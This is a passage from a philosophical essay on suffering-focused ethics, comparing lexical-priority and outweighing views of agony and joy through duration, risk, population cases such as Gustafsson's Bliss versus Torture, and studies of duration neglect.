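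The other explanation assumes there are gaps between frames. If each frame lasts 10 milliseconds and a 40-millisecond gap follows it, a person is in pain for only a fifth of the time. More frequent frames of the same length could fill the gaps and make the pain up to five times worse. But as Mogensen points out, this explanation relies on clock time, since the pain is worse because the person spends more of the minute in pain.

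If the frames are truly instantaneous, any finite number of them adds up to zero clock time, so a lifetime of agony would have no duration. Someone who multiplied badness by clock time would then have to count frames instead.

### Whether Simone's copies suffer equally

None of this explains away the intuition about Simone, but Mogensen answers two arguments for it. One is that experiences nobody can tell apart from the inside must be equally good or bad. A counterexample would be two minds with almost no memory that feel the same perfectly steady pain, one for one second and the other for two, and then cease to exist. Neither mind can ever tell which of the two it is, yet the two-second pain is surely worse.

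This refutes the principle, but a supporter of felt time can agree about the two minds. As Mogensen acknowledges, the felt length of a long pain can be the sum of the felt lengths of its parts, even if the sufferer never grasps the whole. The two-second pain may have twice as many parts. Simone's copies all have the same parts at different speeds, so the example of the two minds doesn't settle whether the copies' pains are equally bad.

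The other argument is that a mind is a computation, and that the same computation has the same value however long it takes. The standard mathematical model of computation lists the steps in order but doesn't include how long each one takes. Mogensen replies that this is a gap in the model. Experience takes time, and we can't conclude that time is irrelevant from a model that leaves it out.

That is a good reply to an argument from the model, but it doesn't show that clock time matters. Mogensen doesn't claim that it does, and gives some credence to the idea that neither clock time nor felt time is fundamentally what makes a longer pain worse. Someone who finds it obvious that the fast copy of Simone suffers as much as the slow one may reasonably trust that judgement more than any current theory of felt time.

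### A picosecond that feels like an hour

A picosecond of agony could seem like an hour if the victim had false memories of being in agony for the rest of the hour, but it wouldn't be as bad as an hour of agony. Mogensen compares six minutes of pain with one minute of pain accompanied by false memories of five more, and the single minute is clearly less bad.

The two clocks give different durations only if the picosecond contains everything that happens in an hour of agony, as it would if Simone's life ran 3.6 × 10¹⁵ times faster than normal. No human nervous system could do this. If one did, the choice of clock would make an enormous difference to some views and none to others. The table assumes that a million years of joy makes up for an ordinary hour of agony on the outweighing view, and that the minimum-duration view requires one minute.

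| View | Measured by the clock | Measured by how long it feels |
|---|---|---|
| Outweighing view | 9 milliseconds of joy outweighs it | A million years of joy outweighs it |
| Minimum-duration view | Enough joy outweighs it | No amount of joy outweighs it |
| Any-duration view | No amount of joy outweighs it | No amount of joy outweighs it |

The any-duration view has the same implications on both clocks because it doesn't depend on how long the agony lasts. Its supporters can't make the picosecond case less troubling by saying that a picosecond might feel like an hour, since they must reach the same verdict on a picosecond of agony that feels like a picosecond, if that is possible.

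Felt time might not be divisible into trillionths. On Merino-Rajme's theory, one frame is one unit of felt time, however long it lasts on the clock, so nobody can feel a trillionth of a unit. The picosecond argument could then shorten agony only to a single frame, just as it could shorten it only to 50 milliseconds if that is the shortest agony.

A more radical possibility is that an isolated moment of agony isn't bad at all. According to *What Happens in a Moment*, the moments into which the brain groups events are too short to give any sense of duration. Suppose that an isolated moment of agony therefore has no felt duration, and that badness is proportional to felt duration. Then no number of isolated moments is bad, though enough moments in a row make up a felt second of agony. A second of agony would therefore be worse than any number of its parts taken separately, and the picosecond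 argument would fail even without a special moral rule about minimum durations.

But a moment can be too short to seem long and still hurt. Anyone who gives that answer has to say that a million isolated moments in one woman's life, each as intense as burning alive, do her no harm. The minimum-duration view at least requires some joy to make up for them.

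## What lexical priority says about tiny risks

Nobody knows whether agony can last only a picosecond, but a one-in-a-trillion chance of a second of agony is certainly possible. A lexical view that counts agony in proportion to how long it lasts treats the two alike. In the model that gives each world a pair of numbers, with agony first, a picosecond of agony adds 10⁻¹² seconds to the first number. To value a gamble, we multiply each outcome's value by its probability and add the results. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a second of agony therefore also adds 10⁻¹² seconds, and no amount of joy outweighs it.

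The argument for this resembles the picosecond argument, but uses a lottery with a trillion tickets. One ticket will give its holder a second of agony, and every ticket also brings some joy, J. Each ticket a woman takes raises her chance of agony by one trillionth, so if J makes up for the risk of one ticket, it seems to make up for the risk of every other ticket too. But if she takes them all, she is certain to suffer the second of agony in return for 10¹² × J of joy. Anyone who thinks no joy can outweigh a second of agony must deny that J makes up for the risk of even one ticket.

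The agony in this argument always lasts a full second, so requiring a minimum duration doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose agony must last one second to gain priority. Enough joy can then outweigh half a second of agony, but no amount of joy can outweigh a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a full second, so someone with this view should choose the certain half second over that chance.

Suppose a government is choosing between two policies for ten billion people. The cautious policy carries a 10 percent chance that one person will suffer an hour of agony. The generous policy raises that chance by 10⁻¹⁵, about the chance of tossing fifty heads in a row, and gives everyone a thousand extra years of joy. On a lexical view, the cautious policy is better, even though the generous one adds ten trillion years of joy and only 3.6 picoseconds of expected agony.

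On the outweighing view, if a million years of joy makes up for a second of agony, less than two minutes of joy makes up for the extra risk.

### The continuity axiom

Lexical views reach this verdict because they reject continuity, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs in order to apply. Continuity requires that a gamble between a good and a terrible outcome be better than a certain middling one if the chance of the terrible outcome is small enough, and worse if the chance of the good one is small enough. People seem to accept something like this when they drive across town for a better dinner, even though the drive slightly raises their chance of burning in a crash.

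This condition concerns slight differences in probability, while the condition of the same name in Kahneman and colleagues' appendix concerns slight differences in how an experience feels.

Suppose the good outcome is (0, 100), the middling one is (0, 1) and the terrible one, a second of agony, is (1, 0). A gamble with a chance *p* of the agony, and otherwise the good outcome, has the value (*p*, 100 × (1 − *p*)). However small *p* is, the first number is above zero, so the gamble is worse than the middling outcome.

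Bergman is right that someone can reject continuity without exposing themselves to a sure loss. Someone who ranks gambles by these pairs trades only for a gamble that ranks higher, so no series of trades can leave them with a gamble that ranks lower than the one they started with. The ranking also satisfies the theorem's independence condition, so giving two options the same extra chance of the same outcome never changes which is better. This protects them from schemes that get people to abandon a good plan halfway through.

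People who give lexical priority to avoiding agony can come very close to a sure loss. Suppose a trader offers to lower someone's chance of agony by 10⁻¹⁵ for $1,000 that the customer would otherwise have spent only on pleasure. The customer will almost certainly get nothing for the money, and would have paid the same for a reduction of 10⁻³⁰. People who believe that no pleasure is worth any agony will think the money well spent, so this is an objection only for those who already doubt that belief.

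### What Hausner showed

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what still follows from the theorem's other assumptions without continuity. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, explain the result for a finite number of possible outcomes. If a person can rank all gambles, and the ranking is transitive and satisfies independence, we can reproduce it by giving each gamble a list of expected utilities and comparing the lists in dictionary order. With *n* possible outcomes, the list never needs more than *n* − 1 entries. Ordinary expected utility is the special case in which one entry is enough. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* later gave a simpler derivation of Hausner's result.

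Hausner's result shows that people who reject only continuity still have an orderly theory of choice. Within each entry, they multiply utility by probability, much as time-linear aggregation multiplies badness by duration. If the first entry measures agony, halving the chance of agony halves its weight, but no chance is small enough to ignore. The result doesn't imply that agony belongs in the first entry, or that anyone should have more than one entry.

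How lexical priority ranks risks depends on what the first entry measures. Blume and colleagues describe an investor who first minimises the chance of ruin and then, among gambles with the same chance of ruin, maximises expected wealth. Someone who minimised the chance of any agony in the same way would prefer a 1 percent chance that a million people suffer it to a 2 percent chance that one person does. Once some agony was certain, further victims would make no difference to the first entry. Defenders of lexical priority can avoid both results by using the expected amount of agony instead of the chance that there will be any.

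Ranked entries also handle probability better than simply calling something infinitely valuable. Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* illustrates this with the choice between Haydn's life and the oyster's. If Haydn's life has infinite value, a 1 percent chance of it has the same infinite expected value as the certainty of it. With two ranked entries, the first for goods such as love and meaning and the second for mild pleasure, the 1 percent chance has a hundredth of the certainty's expected value in the first entry. Similarly, if agony were simply infinitely bad, nobody would have a reason to reduce its chance from 99 percent to 1 percent.

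### Chocolate or vanilla

In reply to Bergman, Thornley objected that lexical priority makes happiness nearly irrelevant to personal choices. Under lexical priority, someone choosing an ice cream flavour should first work out which one leads to less expected agony, and consider taste only if the amounts are exactly equal, which they almost never are. For example, the chocolate might be at the far end of the counter, and walking there would slightly raise the chance of a bad fall. On the outweighing view, this risk counts too, but the better taste can easily make up for it.

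A defender can reply that nobody should spend time calculating the risks of ice cream, because they could use that time to prevent far more agony. That is sensible advice, but it gives taste no weight of its own against the risk. If someone happened to know that vanilla was safer by 10⁻¹⁵, and that the choice affected nobody's agony in any other way, lexical priority would still require them to choose vanilla, however much they preferred chocolate.

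Thornley's other argument uses many small increases in risk. It starts with a world that contains an hour of suffering just below the lexical threshold and enough happy people to outweigh it. Each change adds a one-in-a-million chance that the hour will be agony instead, and makes the happy people's lives vastly better. Thornley thinks each change is plausibly an improvement. After a million changes, the agony is certain. If every change is an improvement, the last world is better than the first, which was already better than an empty world, so the joy in the last world outweighs the agony.

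This resembles the spectrum argument, except that the small steps are in probability. Even if agony feels completely different from suffering just below the threshold, as Bergman hoped, the chance of agony can still rise by one in a million.

Defenders of lexical priority also have to reject more steps here than in a sequence of ever milder pains, where they can accept thousands and reject one. Here every step adds the same amount of expected agony, so they must say that all million changes make things worse. That is consistent, but they can't explain the argument's appeal by saying that one bad step is easy to miss among many good ones.

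### Populations with uncertain futures

Thornley's paper develops the same idea for populations. Arrhenius also proved several theorems that no ranking of populations satisfies a short list of attractive conditions. The theorems assume that a finite number of slight losses can take someone from an excellent life to a terrible one. This assumption can be false on a lexical view. Suppose each life has two numbers, as Haydn's and the oyster's did. If losing any amount of love is never a slight loss, no series of slight losses leads from a life with love to a life without it. Thornley shows that adding up each number across people and ranking the totals in dictionary order satisfies all five conditions of Arrhenius's sixth theorem.

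But every real choice has uncertain results, and the risk of losing love can be slight even if losing it is never a slight loss. Thornley therefore replaces conditions about slight losses with conditions about slight increases in risk. Roughly, the new conditions require that a large enough gain for others can make up for a slightly greater risk that one person's life goes worse. Lexical views can't satisfy all of them. On the view with two numbers, for example, no gain in mild pleasure, for any number of people, makes up for a one-in-a-million risk that one person loses love.

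No ranking satisfies all the conditions of the new theorems, so they don't specifically support the outweighing view. Total utilitarianism already violated one of Arrhenius's conditions, because it allows enough barely good lives to make up for terrible ones. Lexical views had seemed to escape such theorems, and Thornley removes that advantage.

### Ignoring risks below a cutoff

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone who believes in lexical priority has three ways to treat uncertainty. Applied to agony and joy, they are:

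- No amount of joy makes up for any chance of agony above zero.
- Enough joy makes up for any chance of agony short of certainty.
- Enough joy makes up for a chance of agony below some cutoff, but no amount makes up for a chance above it.

If lexical priority covers only extreme suffering that is certain, it hardly ever applies, because almost nothing is certain. Enough joy could then make up for a 99.9999 percent chance that a million people will be tortured, which nobody moved by the case for lexical priority would accept.

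A cutoff is more tempting, since people ignore tiny risks every day. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million, and two treatments each bring great joy with a 0.9-in-a-million risk of agony. Each treatment is acceptable whether or not the patient has the other. Together they carry a risk of about 1.8 in a million, which is above the cutoff, so no amount of joy can make up for it. This violates Huemer's principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which says that if each of two acts is right whether or not one does the other, doing both is right.

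The problem grows with the number of risks. If ten billion people each take a one-in-ten-million risk of agony in return for some joy, each risk is below the cutoff, but about a thousand people will suffer agony. A defender who accepts these risks lets joy outweigh about a thousand almost certain agonies, even though under lexical priority no amount of joy can outweigh one.

Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials. Suppose that punishing someone is absolutely wrong if the chance that they are innocent is above 1 percent, and that courts are a thousand times more careful than this, convicting only when the chance is below one in 100,000. If they convict a million defendants who each have a chance of innocence just below that limit, they will still punish about ten innocent people.

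One repair is to apply the cutoff to whole series of acts, but then a society could hardly have courts, because the total risk of punishing someone innocent would soon exceed any reasonable cutoff. If the total includes other people's acts, each conviction makes the next one harder to justify. Counting only a person's own acts avoids this, but two members of the same jury may then need different standards of proof because one has served before. The world's total risk of agony would already have crossed a cutoff, just as its total suffering would have crossed the earlier threshold, so every further risk would have priority.

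Another repair is to hold that no amount of good can justify exposing any one person to more than a certain risk of torture, say 10 percent. Huemer compares two acts. The first has a 10.1 percent chance of torturing one person. The second picks one of ten groups at random and tortures all million people in it. Each person in the ten groups faces only a 10 percent risk, so enough good can justify the second act, even though it is certain to torture a million people, while nothing can justify the first. This is a decisive objection to a limit based only on the risk to each person.

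*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) rejects this line of criticism and argues that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance about risk. Huemer instead prefers to give up lexical priority. If a harm that is sure to happen counts against an act with some finite weight W, a chance *p* of that harm counts with weight *p* × W. Small risks then have small weights, and the weights of many small risks add up to a large one.

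### Bergman's answer

Bergman tries to avoid Huemer's remaining option but fails, and so accepts that no amount of joy makes up for any chance of extreme suffering. Bergman mainly argues that multiplying both sides of a trade by the same number shouldn't change whether it is good. Accepting a one-in-ten-billion chance of lifelong torture in exchange for one blissful life is therefore good only if accepting one certain lifetime of torture in exchange for ten billion blissful lives is good. Bergman finds the second trade horrifying and so rejects the first.

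If the multiplication is legitimate, this shows that we must accept both trades or reject both, but not which to do. People who are sure that a blissful life is worth a one-in-ten-billion risk can accept the second trade too. Bergman admits to some discomfort and attributes it to the brain's tendency to round tiny probabilities down to zero. That tendency is real, but it can't be the whole explanation, because many people who accept a one-in-a-million risk of a terrible injury to go on holiday would still accept it after a careful reminder that the risk isn't zero.

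Bergman is also more confident about small risks than about brief agony, which remained an open question. The two positions are compatible if agony must last a while to gain priority. But if the minimum is one second, as in the earlier example, the view implies that half a second of certain agony is better than even the remotest chance of a full second. Any other minimum has the same kind of implication.

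### Imprecise probabilities

A commenter on Bergman's essay suggested a way to give joy more influence. If we had exact probabilities, two options would almost never carry the same expected agony, so agony would decide nearly every choice. But nobody has exact probabilities for most things. We can instead use several reasonable estimates, and count one option as better with respect to agony only if it has less expected agony under all of them. If the estimates disagree, agony doesn't settle the choice, and joy may.

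This is a good answer to the ice cream case, where nobody could defend a precise estimate of either risk. But treating disagreement between estimates as a tie causes trouble. Suppose someone likes chocolate best, then strawberry, then vanilla, and has two estimates of the chance that each will lead to an equally long agony:

| Flavour | One estimate (per trillion) | Other estimate (per trillion) |
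|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 1 | 4 |
| Strawberry | 3 | 3 |
| Chocolate | 2 | 5 |

The two estimates disagree about whether vanilla or strawberry is safer, so the person goes by taste and prefers strawberry. They also disagree about strawberry and chocolate, so the person again goes by taste and prefers chocolate. But both estimates make vanilla safer than chocolate, so the person prefers vanilla to chocolate. The person could therefore pay for each trade in turn and end up with the original flavour. The ranking by pairs avoids this kind of sure loss.

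The person can avoid it by saying that when estimates disagree, neither option is better. They may still choose strawberry over vanilla for its taste, but the taste doesn't make it the better option. This resembles Nebel's treatment of amounts that can't be ranked, and it weakens the role that joy was supposed to regain.

Imprecision also doesn't help when all reasonable estimates agree on the difference in risk. If the generous policy adds exactly a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of agony on each of them, the cautious policy is still better under lexical priority. And if the estimates disagree about most decisions, large and small, giving agony priority will rarely settle anything important.

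### What priority would mean in practice

Huemer objects that if any chance of promoting a higher value takes priority, people should devote nearly everything to promoting that value. *Lexical priority to extreme suffering* (Vinding, 2022) replies that giving extreme suffering priority over mild suffering doesn't give it priority over every other bad, such as premature death or rights violations. People may also have duties that sometimes forbid them to minimise suffering.

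Even someone who cares only about reducing extreme suffering need not do just one kind of work. As a society spends more on the most effective projects, further spending on them does less good, and other projects become more effective by comparison. Reducing suffering on a large scale also requires many kinds of knowledge, political skill and cooperation, and an individual may need to explore several causes before finding the best one. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that everyone would have to do the same narrow work. It doesn't answer Thornley, because research and friendship would justify a tiny risk of agony only if they helped reduce agony elsewhere.

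Vinding argues that preventing suffering that looks mild often has some chance of preventing agony, because we can't always tell how much others are suffering. A person with severe depression may look well, and a patient who wakes in terrible pain during surgery may look unconscious. It is even harder to tell how much animals suffer. Ignoring mild suffering may also make people more likely to ignore worse suffering.

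Vinding gives an example in which we can help either a billion small beings, each with a 10 percent chance of being able to suffer extremely, or a million larger ones, each with a 51 percent chance. We should expect 100 million of the small beings and 510,000 of the larger ones to be capable of extreme suffering. If those beings experience it equally often and live equally long, helping the small beings prevents nearly 200 times as much expected agony, although each of them probably can't feel any. Someone who rounded 10 percent down to zero and 51 percent up to certainty would help the wrong group. But Vinding doesn't think people should rely on such calculations alone, because the probabilities may be badly wrong.

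Vinding also describes a view that gives extreme suffering priority in practice but not in theory. One instance of the worst suffering might be finitely bad, yet worse than all the mild suffering that could physically occur in the part of the universe we can affect. Suppose it is a thousand times as bad as that total. A one-in-a-million chance of it is then only a thousandth as bad as the total, so preventing enough mild suffering could be more important than removing the risk. Someone with this view can refuse to accept a certainty of agony to prevent any physically possible amount of mild suffering, without having to treat a 10⁻¹⁵ risk of agony as more important than all that mild suffering.

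## The unwelcome conclusions compared

Supporters of lexical priority seldom deny that it has strange consequences, but they usually reply that the outweighing view has worse ones. Judging that reply requires comparing the hard cases for both sides, because a case that seems to refute one view is often similar to a case that troubles the other. Some of the best-known cases count only against the view that even a pinprick outranks joy, so they don't affect threshold views.

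### Ending a good world

The any-duration view ranks an empty world above ten billion delightful lives that include a picosecond of agony. The minimum-duration view gives the same ranking if the agony lasts an hour. Vinding accepts such rankings because he thinks no good can make up for suffering that the sufferer finds unbearable.

If the empty world is better, it seems better for the populated one to end. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) traces this objection to Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in Swedish in 1955 against his own theory. Hedenius held that there are evils that no good can counterbalance, so the original target was close to a threshold view. R. N. Smart published an English version aimed at negative utilitarianism in 1958, and most later writers have followed Smart.

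Negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right to painlessly kill every sentient being on Earth if someone could. It implies this even if the world has become a paradise that will contain only a little mild suffering. Threshold views don't imply this about the paradise as long as the suffering stays mild. But if somebody there is going to suffer agony, threshold views combined with the claim that we should always bring about the best outcome also imply that killing everyone would be right.

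Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise happiness minus suffering, has the same problem. It implies that killing everyone would be right if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness. It also implies that killing everyone in a perfect paradise would be right if the killer could replace them with beings who were slightly happier in total. Negative utilitarianism implies that this replacement would be wrong if the new beings would suffer more than the old ones, however much more happiness they had.

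This defence works well for negative utilitarianism but less well for threshold views, on which joy also has value. If a paradise without agony has 100 units of joy and its replacement would have 101, the replacement is better on a threshold view too. Someone who accepts such a view and always aims at the best outcome must therefore approve of killing everyone to prevent agony, and also to increase joy when this adds no agony.

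Knutsson thinks the best argument for the negative utilitarian may be that killing to prevent harm is less objectionable than killing to produce something good. People accept putting down an injured animal, or shooting someone about to attack a crowd. But killing the animal spares it suffering, and the attacker is responsible for the threat. Nearly everyone in the paradise is neither suffering nor threatening anyone, so these examples give little support to killing them.

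Knutsson also doubts that killing everyone would reduce suffering in practice. If only humans died, wild animals would have more room to multiply, and if all animals died, beings that suffer could evolve again. Bergman makes similar points and adds that nobody can end all sentient life, and that irreversible acts require special caution. If ten people could each end the world and nine rightly judged that they shouldn't, the tenth could still do it alone. The Center for Reducing Suffering stresses the benefits of compromise, since people with very different values already agree on preventing the worst outcomes.

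These are strong reasons not to try to destroy anything, but they don't change the ranking of outcomes. Suppose an exploding star will end all life instantly and painlessly, and nobody can prevent it. Without the explosion, life would continue for a billion years in near-perfect happiness, with one hour of agony. This case involves no killing and nobody to cooperate with, but threshold views still imply that the explosion is the better outcome. Bergman points out that painless annihilation is clearly better than a thousand people being tortured forever with no happiness. Most supporters of the outweighing view would agree, but this doesn't make it easier to believe that the explosion is better than a billion happy years.

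The outweighing view also has the odd implication that if ten billion delightful lives could have existed on a barren planet, its emptiness is a loss equal to the full value of those lives. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2022) recalls that, as a classical utilitarian, he found it counterintuitive that the absence of sentient life is tragic, and few people mourn barren planets. Still, it is easier to accept that we should mourn them than that we should welcome the exploding star.

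### Torture in return for joy

The worst cases for the outweighing view involve accepting torture for the sake of joy. They build on Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which Mogensen quotes. This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Total utilitarianism implies this because enough small amounts of well-being add up to more than any fixed total.

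The Very Repugnant Conclusion adds torture to the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose one world has ten billion flourishing people whose lives are worth 100 units each. Another has ten billion tortured people whose lives are worth −10,000 units each, and a crowd whose lives are worth 1 unit each. The second world has the higher total once the crowd exceeds 101 trillion people. A supporter of the outweighing view can count torture as a billion times worse, but a large enough crowd would still outweigh it.

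Not everyone who holds the outweighing view has to accept this. Mogensen considers a ranking that uses separate numbers for deep and trivial goods. On this ranking, no number of barely good lives makes up for a tortured one, but enough excellent lives do. This removes the most degrading part of the trade, but it still allows what Bergman objects to most, which is creating torture along with enough happy lives to outweigh it.

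On threshold views, no amount of joy can outweigh the agony in the tortured lives, so these views avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion. But enough joy can outweigh any milder suffering, so adding up the joy of barely good lives leads to a similar conclusion about suffering just below the threshold. A population of ten billion people who spend their lives in such suffering, plus enough people whose lives are barely good, would be better than a population of ten billion flourishing people.

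Bruce Tsai's two futures are a harder case for threshold views. On these views, shortening seventy years of agony by an hour makes the future better, even if a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives are instead spent just below the threshold. If each human life lasts eighty years, the human lives alone contain 80 trillion years of suffering that is almost agony. Tsai regards this as an extreme form of the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

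A defender could answer that the Very Repugnant Conclusion lets trivial pleasures outweigh torture, whereas Tsai's trade at least relieves somebody in agony. That difference is real, and it matters to people who think the worst off should come first. But it is hard to see how accepting Tsai's trade takes suffering seriously, since the person it relieves will still be in agony for seventy years minus an hour, and two trillion others will suffer nearly as badly for life.

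### Bliss versus Torture

In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Johan Gustafsson grants that many objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts that apply equally to classical utilitarianism. Gustafsson's "Bliss versus Torture" is supposed to be an exception. The same people exist in both outcomes, for the same length of time:

- A: Everyone has a century of pure bliss, followed by a pinprick.
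- B: One person has a century of torture, and everyone else has a century without pleasure or pain.

If every second of torture is as bad as a thousand pinpricks, a century of it is as bad as about 3.2 trillion pinpricks. With more people than that, A contains more suffering than B, so negative utilitarianism implies that we should choose B. Yet A seems better for everyone, and it has less torture, more equality and a better fate for the worst off.

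In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Vinding answers that the case doesn't affect threshold views, because A contains nothing worse than a pinprick, which isn't agony. The case works only against views that both give any suffering priority over joy and let enough pinpricks add up to something worse than torture.

Vinding then removes the bliss from A, leaving a neutral century followed by a minor pain. Classical utilitarianism now also implies that, with enough people, we should choose the torture. So in Gustafsson's original case the theory avoids the torture only because of the bliss. This is a fair point, although supporters of the outweighing view can use the spectrum argument to defend choosing torture over enough minor pains. Some philosophers don't find such conclusions repugnant. Mogensen notes that Blackorby, Bossert and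 Donaldson can't see what is repugnant about ranking enough barely bad lives below ten billion lives of agony.

Vinding also offers a counterpart with "micro pleasures", which are exactly as intense as tiny pains and cancel them out on the classical view:

- A1: Everyone has a neutral century, followed by one tiny pain.
- B1: One person has a century of torture. Everyone else has fifty years of tiny pains and fifty years of tiny pleasures, followed by two more tiny pleasures.

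For everyone but the victim, B1 is three units better than A1. If a tiny pain is as bad as a pinprick, classical utilitarianism implies that we should choose B1 once there are a little over a trillion people.

Gustafsson anticipated this case in a footnote, arguing that if the tiny pleasures really match the tiny pains, the pleasures should outweigh the pains, and that anyone who doubts this may be imagining pleasures that are too weak. Most people should then prefer life in B1, or at least not strongly prefer A1. Vinding objects that this argument assumes the classical view and ignores the tortured person.

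Both of them have a point. The two cases aren't perfectly alike, because Gustafsson's A seems better than B for every person, including the one who would be tortured, whereas B1 may be slightly better than A1 for everyone but the victim. But it isn't clear why this difference should excuse B1, where someone is tortured to give others pleasures they would hardly notice.

Vinding's other counterpart is closer to Gustafsson's. In A2, everyone has a neutral century. In B2, one person has a century of torture, and everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny pleasure. On the classical view, the fifty years of torture and the fifty years of pleasure cancel out, so with more than about 3.2 trillion people, the tiny pleasures outweigh the one person's century of torture and B2 is better. B2 then contains about 160 trillion years of torture, and most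 people would surely prefer to live in A2.

A supporter of the outweighing view can reasonably reply that fifty years of pleasure doesn't make up for fifty years of torture. But the case can be restated with longer lives. If a trillion years of bliss makes up for a second of torture, each person needs about 1.6 billion trillion years of bliss after the fifty years of torture. That life resembles the deal that Bergman's egoist refuses, and whether it is worth having is the original question.

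Gustafsson has a separate case against threshold views:

- C: Everyone has a century of pure bliss, and at the end one person briefly has the mildest pain that counts as severe.
- D: Everyone has a century of pain just below that level.

If severe pain has lexical priority, D is better no matter how many people there are. A minimum-duration view avoids this conclusion only if the severe pain is shorter than the minimum.

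Vinding answers that someone could put the line where mere discomfort ends and real pain begins, so that D contains only discomfort. This makes D less terrible, but it also means, as mentioned earlier, that no joy outweighs even a stubbed toe. Vinding also notes that classical utilitarians give a barely perceptible pain more weight than any number of neutral experiences. But neutral experiences have no value to add up, whereas everyone in D suffers for a century. Vinding's more promising reply is that lexical views without a sharp threshold don't imply that D is better.

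### The verdicts side by side

The table shows which outcome is better on each kind of view. The last column covers views that add up all suffering, including pinpricks, and give any amount of it priority over joy. The table assumes that any agony lasts long enough to have priority, that the populations are as large as each case requires, and that the happy lives contain no suffering except where stated.

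| Choice | Outweighing view | Threshold views | Any suffering outranks joy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten billion delightful lives with an hour of agony, or an empty world | Delightful lives | Empty world | Empty world |
| Bliss and a pinprick for all, or torture for one and neutral lives for the rest | Bliss | Bliss | Torture |
| Neutral lives and a pinprick for all, or torture for one and neutral lives for the rest | Torture | Pinpricks | Torture |
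| Neutral lives for all, or torture for one and a tiny pleasure for everyone else | Torture | Neutral lives | Neutral lives |
| Flourishing lives, or tortured lives with enough barely good ones | Tortured and barely good lives | Flourishing lives | Flourishing lives |
| Bliss for all and a little agony for one, or a century of near-agony for all | Bliss | Near-agony | Bliss |
| Seventy years of agony and two trillion happy lives, or an hour less agony and two trillion lives of near-agony | Happy lives | Near-agony | Happy lives |

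If the outweighing view is wrong, it is because it permits agony for something that seems too trivial. Threshold views never permit more agony, so their worst results involve sacrificing joy or permitting huge amounts of suffering almost as bad as agony. The views in the last column share some of the worst results of both. They rank the empty world above the delightful lives, and torture above a large enough number of pinpricks.

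Most people will want to reject something in every column. Anyone choosing between the columns by intuition therefore has to decide which reactions are reliable, and many of these cases involve lengths of time and numbers of people that nobody has experienced.

### Remembering and judging duration

The cold-water experiment described earlier comes from *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993). The participants, all male students, turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. After a minute, the rating was about 8.4 in both trials. During the extra thirty seconds of the longer trial, the water warmed by about one degree and the rating fell by an average of 2.65 points.

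This fall in discomfort explains most of the preference for the longer trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 chose to repeat the longer trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no improvement, six chose the shorter trial and five chose the longer one. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial, so constant reporting hadn't caused the effect.

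Kahneman and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people used someone else's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes, to judge how bad an episode was for that person. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second series added five more minutes of discomfort to the first.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested a milder ending to the procedure on 682 patients. For a random half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than the earlier part. These patients rated the last few minutes at 1.7 out of 10 for pain, compared with 2.5 for the others, and later rated the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4 rather than 4.9. Over the next five years or so, 53 percent of them came back for another colonoscopy,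 compared with 48 percent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, though it became clearer when the researchers took account of patients' medical histories and findings.

The intervention lengthened the average procedure by less than a minute, so by itself it provides little evidence about the effect of duration. A more relevant finding is that patients' ratings of the whole procedure had a correlation of only 0.10 with its length, compared with 0.56 with the average pain.

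Both sides can use these results. A picosecond of agony has the same peak as an hour of it, so someone who judged pain by its peak would think the two nearly equally bad. A critic could therefore suspect that the any-duration view is a quirk of memory treated as a moral principle. But participants in these experiments judged pain from memory, and most people who consider a picosecond of agony directly find it trivial. Kahneman and colleagues also expect duration to matter more when an episode is far longer or shorter than expected.

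Duration neglect could also explain why Bergman's egoist refuses seventy years of torture for any length of bliss. If people barely register length, a trillion years of bliss may seem little better than a thousand. They would also underrate how much worse seventy years of torture is than one year, which would partly offset the first error. But the bliss in these deals lasts vastly longer than the torture, so ignoring length reduces its apparent value more.

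### Judging numbers of people

People also have trouble with large populations. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot study in which Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people about a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, it would also give another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. In the other, it would give ten people a minute each. None of the 14 would press the button in either version.

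Rozin and Royzman then asked how much pleasure would be enough. When one person received all the pleasure, the lowest answer was 800 minutes. When each person received one minute, 13 of the 14 participants said no number of people would be enough. If pleasures add up, 800 minutes for one person are worth the same as one minute each for 800 people. Anyone who accepted a finite number in the first version but none in the second was evidently not adding up pleasure this way. However, the study was tiny, and Rozin and Royzman asked participants what they would do, so some may have been refusing to hurt anyone rather than ranking the outcomes.

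Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants on how people judge the value of whole populations. In the first group of experiments, participants thought a world needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, people wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world.

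A ratio of 100 to 1 gives suffering considerable but finite extra weight, so it would count against lexical priority if it applied to extreme suffering. But an unhappy life needn't contain agony, and an average doesn't show whether some people would refuse at any ratio. In Tomasik's informal survey of 99 people, cited by the Center for Reducing Suffering, about 45 percent would not accept a minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. That is substantial support for lexical priority, though it also suggests that more than half of people would accept some such offer.

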